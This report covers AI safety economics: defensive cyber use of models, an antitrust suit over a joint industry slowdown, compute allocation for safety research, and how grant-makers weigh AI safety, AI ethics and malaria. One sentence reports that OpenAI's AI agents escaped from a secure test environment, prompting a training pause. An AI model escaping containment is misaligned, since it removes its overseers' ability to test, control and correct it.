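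They can also point to results. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) says defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. This benefits people who never bought anything from Anthropic, but a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it, so the number of flaws fixed would be a better measure.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion, about 2.5% of the company's annual revenue at its September rate, to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. Discounted access probably costs OpenAI less than its listed value, and some of the organisations may later become paying customers. Even so, the programme is better evidence of concern for others than ordinary sales are, because it reaches defenders who could not pay the full price.

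The developers make a good case for selling defensive tools once models can hack, but their argument does less to justify developing those models so quickly, because the leading companies partly determine how soon attackers get such abilities.

### An agreement to slow down

Developers say they cannot pause for long unless their rivals do too. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Tying a pause to rivals' actions fits the theory that racing developers have too little reason to be cautious, but it also gives each of them a convenient excuse to continue.

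*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors may sue a company that fails to disclose a serious risk, so the warning is poor evidence of how much Anthropic would spend to prevent a catastrophe. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the industry does. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

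On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to develop AI more slowly than they otherwise would, and that subscribers would get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

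The plaintiffs trace the alleged agreement to July, when senior employees of several developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. The statement asked for government support. The plaintiffs do not object to companies lobbying for regulation or an antitrust exemption, or to a company slowing down alone. Within days of the lawsuit, OpenAI paused training on its own for a second time after its AI agents escaped from another secure test environment, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

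The plaintiffs would first have to show that there was an agreement. American courts generally want more than evidence that rivals behaved alike, and a firm can praise a competitor's essay without promising to follow it. A good motive may not excuse an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that it might lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. But courts often allow rivals to write technical standards together, so a shared test for dangerous models would be easier to defend than a shared limit on how fast to build them.

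Amodei anticipated this problem in his essay and asked the American government to mediate, or at least to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that the work did not need to wait for an exemption. Politicians have offered little help so far. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies escape antitrust law, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are meanwhile planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

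Whether subscribers would lose from a slowdown depends on what developers do with their computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a slowdown cuts the share used for research to make models more capable from 66% to 20%. The share for customers rises to 51%, from at most 34% before. Customers would get more computing power, but better models would reach them later.

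A developer could take computing power for safety research from either capability research or customer service. Gan (2026) models this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new model arrives, but customers wait longer for the new model's benefits. If those benefits are large enough, it is better to give customers less service now and keep new models on schedule.

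In Gan's baseline calculation, diverting computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research reduces the chance by at most one more percentage point. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody can yet measure. If those assumptions are roughly right, developers could make AI much safer without agreeing to delay their models, though subscribers would still lose some computing power.

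## How grant-makers rank AI safety, AI ethics and other risks

Coefficient Giving, the biggest grant-maker in AI safety, expects to commit more than $1 billion to the field in 2026. That is over a third of what Gartner expects organisations to spend on securing AI, and more than the AI-related losses that people reported to the FBI for 2025. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures.

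The totals below come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a post from September.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168m | $351m | Over $1bn expected |
| Biosecurity | $30m | $65m | Over $150m so far |

In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million to its AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some commitments cover several years, so the yearly totals exceed what researchers spend in those years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three.

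Coefficient gives two reasons for the increase. Its head of AI and biosecurity grants thinks AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years, citing coding agents and AI companies' revenue growth. Coefficient also expects much more money from new donors, and because organisations need time to hire and plan, it considers a dollar today more useful to them than a dollar in two years.

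Both reasons explain why a funder that already cares about AI would spend sooner, but not why AI deserves the money more than other causes.

Coefficient says staff time is its main limit, and it has cut the time it spends on each decision. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient took 12 days from its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for an institute he is setting up. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. A funder that is short of staff has a reason to prefer large grants, because investigating one $160 million proposal takes less work than investigating 320 proposals for $500,000 each.

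### Other AI safety funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much 13 funders give. Manifund, which runs a public platform for donations, last updated the figures on 1 November.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
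| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m |
| Five smaller funders | $17m | $53m |

The columns add up to about $566 million and $1.85 billion, but some dollars appear twice. If Coefficient gives $10 million to BlueDot Impact and BlueDot passes it on to researchers, the table counts $20 million, although researchers receive only $10 million. Manifund doubts that this double counting changes the overall picture. Even if every dollar from Lightcone Commons, the Tactical Opportunities Fund, BlueDot, Manifund and the small Transformative AI Fund had come from other funders in the table, the 2026 total would fall by only about 6%.

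Different rows can also share a donor. Moskovitz is supplying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he is also backing Lightcone Commons.

Categories that mix AI with other causes distort the total more than double counting does. Manifund's figure of $409 million for Coefficient in 2025 includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and is 17% higher than Coefficient's own figure for AI. Macroscopic's $100 million is its limit for all its focus areas, which include animal welfare.

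Manifund estimates the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme at $250 million. Besides model safety, the programme covers AI's effects on young people and defence against biological and cyber threats. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of these grants, but by November it had not published a list of them.

The foundation could give far more. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and its grants that year totaled about $41 million, or 0.02% of the stake's value.

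Much of the funding the OpenAI Foundation has announced since then is for neither AI safety nor AI ethics, though it may do a lot of good. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes $50 million for 163 local non-profits, about $307,000 each, to explore how AI could help with their work. A separate $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation will help cities use AI in public services.

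### Humanity AI and the limits of labels

Humanity AI is the largest comparable pledge with an ethical focus. The MacArthur Foundation announced in 2025 that it and nine other American foundations, including Ford and Mozilla, had pledged $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security.

Humanity AI's $500 million averages $100 million a year. Coefficient's AI commitments average about $506 million a year from 2024 to 2026, five times as much, and its expected total for 2026 is ten times Humanity AI's yearly average. But Humanity AI is only one source of money for AI ethics, and the foundations will give part of the $500 million through their own programmes. Some of that part might have gone to similar work anyway.

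Individual grants differ in size even more. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten organisations that received $500,000 each from the shared fund. They include the AI Now Institute, which researches AI's effects on workers, the climate and government, and the Pulitzer Center, which trains journalists to report on AI. Another $3 million pays for public discussions of AI, starting in libraries, and $10 million is for a later open call. Coefficient's grant to Resolution is almost nine times the $18 million total.

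It would be easy to call Coefficient's money "safety" and Humanity AI's money "ethics", but several grants fit neither label or both:

- Humanity AI's "security" priority covers driverless cars as well as automated lending decisions. A car that hits a pedestrian is a safety failure, while a biased loan decision is an ethical one.
- Jaan Tallinn, who created the Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly to reduce the risk of extinction, also wants liability laws and labels for AI. Both could help the victims of sexual deepfakes.
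- Coefficient's biosecurity team funds protection against engineered diseases partly because AI may make them easier to create, as Coefficient Giving explains in its call for proposals. The money counts as biosecurity, though the danger comes partly from AI.
- ASU's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertises grants for research on how advanced AI will affect health and economic development. Coefficient runs this programme under global health.

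Sorting grants by what they pay for, instead of by who gives them, would produce different totals. Manifund's new database, Trace, has records of more than 4,900 grants and could make this possible.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many grant-makers compare causes by asking how much harm a problem does, how easily money can reduce it, and how little money it already gets. They call these importance, tractability and neglectedness. Multiplied together, they estimate what an extra dollar achieves:

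good per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more funding) × (% more funding per extra dollar)

The last term favours small fields. An extra $10 million doubles the funding of a $10 million field but adds only 1% to a $1 billion field.

Malaria is a useful comparison because Coefficient funds both causes on a similar scale. It has committed $1 billion in 2026 to health programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends. It has committed another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, including $2 billion for malaria (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

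The importance of AI risk relative to a cause such as malaria depends almost entirely on the probability that AI kills everyone, which nobody can measure. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024. If AI had a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive within ten years, that would average 8.2 million expected deaths a year, about 13 times malaria's toll. At 0.1% the two tolls are close, and at 0.01% malaria's is much higher.

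Malaria ranks higher on tractability because bed nets are cheap and well tested. At an assumed round figure of $5,000 per life saved, $1 billion spent on nets would save 200,000 lives. To save as many lives on average, $1 billion of AI safety grants would have to lower the chance of human extinction by 0.0024 percentage points.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Share of that risk $1bn must remove to match nets |
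|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.24% |
| 0.1% | 2.4% |

A few hundred million dollars a year supported most of the field until recently, so someone who accepts the 1% figure might think 0.24% is an easy target. But nobody can check afterwards whether a grant removed that much risk, whereas researchers can test bed nets by comparing deaths in villages with and without them. Some AI safety work may also increase danger, such as by helping developers build stronger models sooner, and a funder has to subtract that harm.

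Neglectedness is changing fastest, with Coefficient's yearly AI commitments up sixfold since 2024. If the whole field had grown that fast, and each doubling of its budget removed the same amount of risk, an extra dollar would now achieve a sixth of what it did then. Reid accepts that an extra dollar for global health also achieves less as budgets grow, but he expects GiveWell to keep finding more good programmes than it can fund.

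A single grant-maker's budget is a poor measure of how neglected a risk is. Coefficient gives far less to biosecurity than to AI safety, but biosecurity isn't necessarily more neglected, because governments also spend money on preparing for pandemics.

### What a country should pay to avoid extinction

Governments routinely pay far more than $5,000 to save a life. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a life when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than the country's annual GDP of $85,000 a person.

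This is a single sum for removing the entire risk. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP. Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

No amount of spending would remove all the risk, so Jones adds a model of what money can buy. If the country spends g years' worth of GDP in total, his formula for the remaining risk is equivalent to

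δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^g]

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending one year of GDP would remove. For the baseline, Jones sets δ₀ at 1% and both φ and ξ at one half, assumes the danger arrives in ten years, and gives no weight to future generations. The optimal spending in the model is then 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

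| Change from the baseline | Recommended spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year of GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year of GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 |
| Future people count as much as one more present population | 29.5 |

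Apart from concern for future people, the recommended spending depends most on the size of the risk and the share of it that money can remove. More effective spending can lower the recommended amount, because less is needed. The recommendation falls to zero if the risk is 0.1%, or if money can remove only a tenth of the risk. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The average recommendation was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero.

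These percentages seem too high, because the March 2025 draft appears to count only one year's cost for spending that lasts ten years. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 each year would cost each person about $134,000 over the decade, while the risk would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. If the model included all ten years of cost, its baseline result would be to spend nothing, and the risk would have to be 10% for the result to return to 15.8%. In a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the average estimate of the risk was above 10%.

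Smaller sums can be justified without the model. A 1% risk of death for 340 million Americans, valued at $10 million per life, is an expected loss of $34 trillion. Spending $1 billion would be worthwhile if it removed 1/34,000 of that risk. A grant-maker that could buy bed nets instead would have to remove about 1/410 of the risk, even though it counts everyone in the world. A government could therefore be right to fund a safety project that a grant-maker was right to reject.

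### Three views of what should come first

People who put catastrophic risk first point out that extinction is irreversible, and that customers and insurers will not pay enough to prevent it. Some are longtermists, who give great weight to people not yet born, but the argument does not need that premise. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They add that one prominent longtermist argument goes too far for a democracy, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

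Those who put present harms first can answer that false arrests, biased hiring tools and deepfakes already have victims, so no one has to guess how likely these harms are. They also object to letting speculation set the agenda. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi call it a scandal that a science-fiction idea from the 1990s, the sudden arrival of superintelligence, still shapes the debate. John Palfrey, who runs the MacArthur Foundation, thinks decisions about AI matter too much to leave to a few companies, which is a reason to fund the people those decisions affect.

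The present-harms view is strongest on evidence and fairness. It is weaker as a complete guide to spending, because a funder that waited for people to be harmed would do nothing to prevent a sudden disaster. The weakness of the catastrophic-risk view is that a large enough hypothetical disaster can outweigh any real harm, even if the estimate behind it is little more than a guess.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for a third priority, societal resilience. They expect AI to transform society, but no faster than people and organisations can change. They consider making AI systems follow their developers' intentions only one defence among many. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central.

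A hospital that can keep treating patients when its AI system fails is more resilient, whether the cause is a hacker, a faulty update or a model acting on its own, and it doesn't need to know which of these is most likely. Resilience therefore appeals to a funder who is unsure about the other two views, and it also helps with some present harms.

Whether resilience should come first depends on how fast AI develops. If organisations have decades to adapt, funders can pay for backup systems, better software and stronger public institutions as problems appear. If AI soon improves itself much faster than hospitals and governments can change, those defences may come too late, and they would not help after an extinction. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously enough to include it in the research agenda of STABL, the non-profit they are founding.

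Kapoor and colleagues' claim that resilience is the most neglected defence is hard to test without an agreed definition. A broad definition would include Coefficient's biosecurity grants and much of the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme. Kapoor and colleagues also have an interest in the answer, since they are starting an organisation that works on resilience.

### Do present and future harms compete for money?

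AI safety and AI ethics compete for money when one donor is choosing between them, which seems uncommon so far. None of Humanity AI's ten foundations appears among Manifund's 13 AI safety funders. If Coefficient spent $100 million less on AI safety, the money would more plausibly go to its existing work on malaria, biosecurity or farm animals than to a group that studies bias. The Ford Foundation usually focuses on inequality, so money it withdrew from AI would probably not go to alignment research.

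Both kinds of funding have also grown since 2024, but this is weaker evidence because each might have grown faster without the other. A better test would be whether donors who support both causes cut funding for one when they increase it for the other.

Safety and ethics groups will probably compete more for funding as AI companies' wealth reaches charities. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Anthropic has since listed its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. These donors have no long-established programmes, so both kinds of group will approach the same people.

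Some grant money may go to neither AI safety nor AI ethics. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a fund, subject to stockholders' approval, and gives help for workers who lose out to AI as an example of what the fund might support. Such help is closer to Humanity AI's work on jobs than to research on misaligned models. Anthropic prefers to do that research inside the company because the research also has commercial value.

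Funders who rely on this wealth share a risk. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion would shrink to about $33 billion, and Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also depend heavily on AI investments. Organisations that had expanded in expectation of donations might then have to lay off their new staff. One commenter thought this might matter less than it seems, because AI safety money would be less valuable if AI progress had stalled.

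Public attention is scarce too. A legislature that spends a year on rules for catastrophic risk may postpone a law on deepfakes. But a law that makes developers pay for harm can serve both causes, because it would help today's victims and give companies a reason to be careful with more powerful systems.

### When to invest instead of giving a grant

Some AI safety work happens in companies, and a grant-maker that wants to support it can make a grant or buy shares. American foundations may make program-related investments (PRIs), which are loans, share purchases and other repayable funding for a charitable purpose. Only a small fraction of them do, according to *A grant isn't always the right tool* (Anderson and Brown, 2026). An investment's legal purpose has to be clear in advance. The legal paper *Beyond PRIs* distinguishes ordinary investments, which a charity must manage with financial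 prudence, from charitable assets, which do not have to earn the highest possible return.

Suppose Coefficient pays $10 million for a tenth of a company that builds a monitor for AI agents. If the company is later worth $500 million and has issued no more shares, the stake is worth $50 million. If Coefficient had made a grant instead, that gain would have gone to the founders and other investors. If the company fails, Coefficient is out $10 million either way.

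An investment therefore makes sense when a company could plausibly earn money, its work also protects people who are not its customers, and it needs money that commercial investors will not provide on suitable terms. Theoretical alignment research has few possible customers, so a grant suits it better. A security company like HiddenLayer can raise $100 million from ordinary investors, so a charity that bought the same shares would mostly replace other investors.

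Founders argue that customers' money and feedback can make safety work grow faster. Coefficient's Project Tailwind invites proposals for new AI safety organisations and offers funding of $200,000 to more than $200 million. The incubator Halcyon Futures already makes both grants of up to $3 million to new non-profits and investments, usually of no more than $5 million.

Owning shares creates a conflict of interest for a grant-maker that also funds policy work. If Coefficient owned part of an auditing company and funded researchers who wanted compulsory audits, critics could say it stood to profit from the law. Coefficient therefore announced on 22 October 2026 that, by default, it would donate any shares it receives from AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI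 and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures would normally keep a financial interest in the companies.

Coefficient expects to make several such investments before the end of 2027, worth hundreds of millions of dollars in total, though grants will remain its main method. The malaria charity may wait years for any cash, or get none, because shares in a young company are hard to sell and may become worthless.

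The policy removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves a smaller one. Coefficient has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years. If the shares paid for millions of nets, Coefficient might give the charity less and spend the difference elsewhere. It could therefore still benefit a little from the companies' success. The policy also does not cover investments that Moskovitz or other donors own personally.

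Giving away the shares also weakens Coefficient's influence. Investors can normally vote against a company's plan to abandon its original aim, but a malaria charity holding the shares has little reason to do so if the new plan would make them more valuable. Coefficient would need to secure any protection against this in the original agreement, for example by requiring independent directors like the one on Apollo's board.
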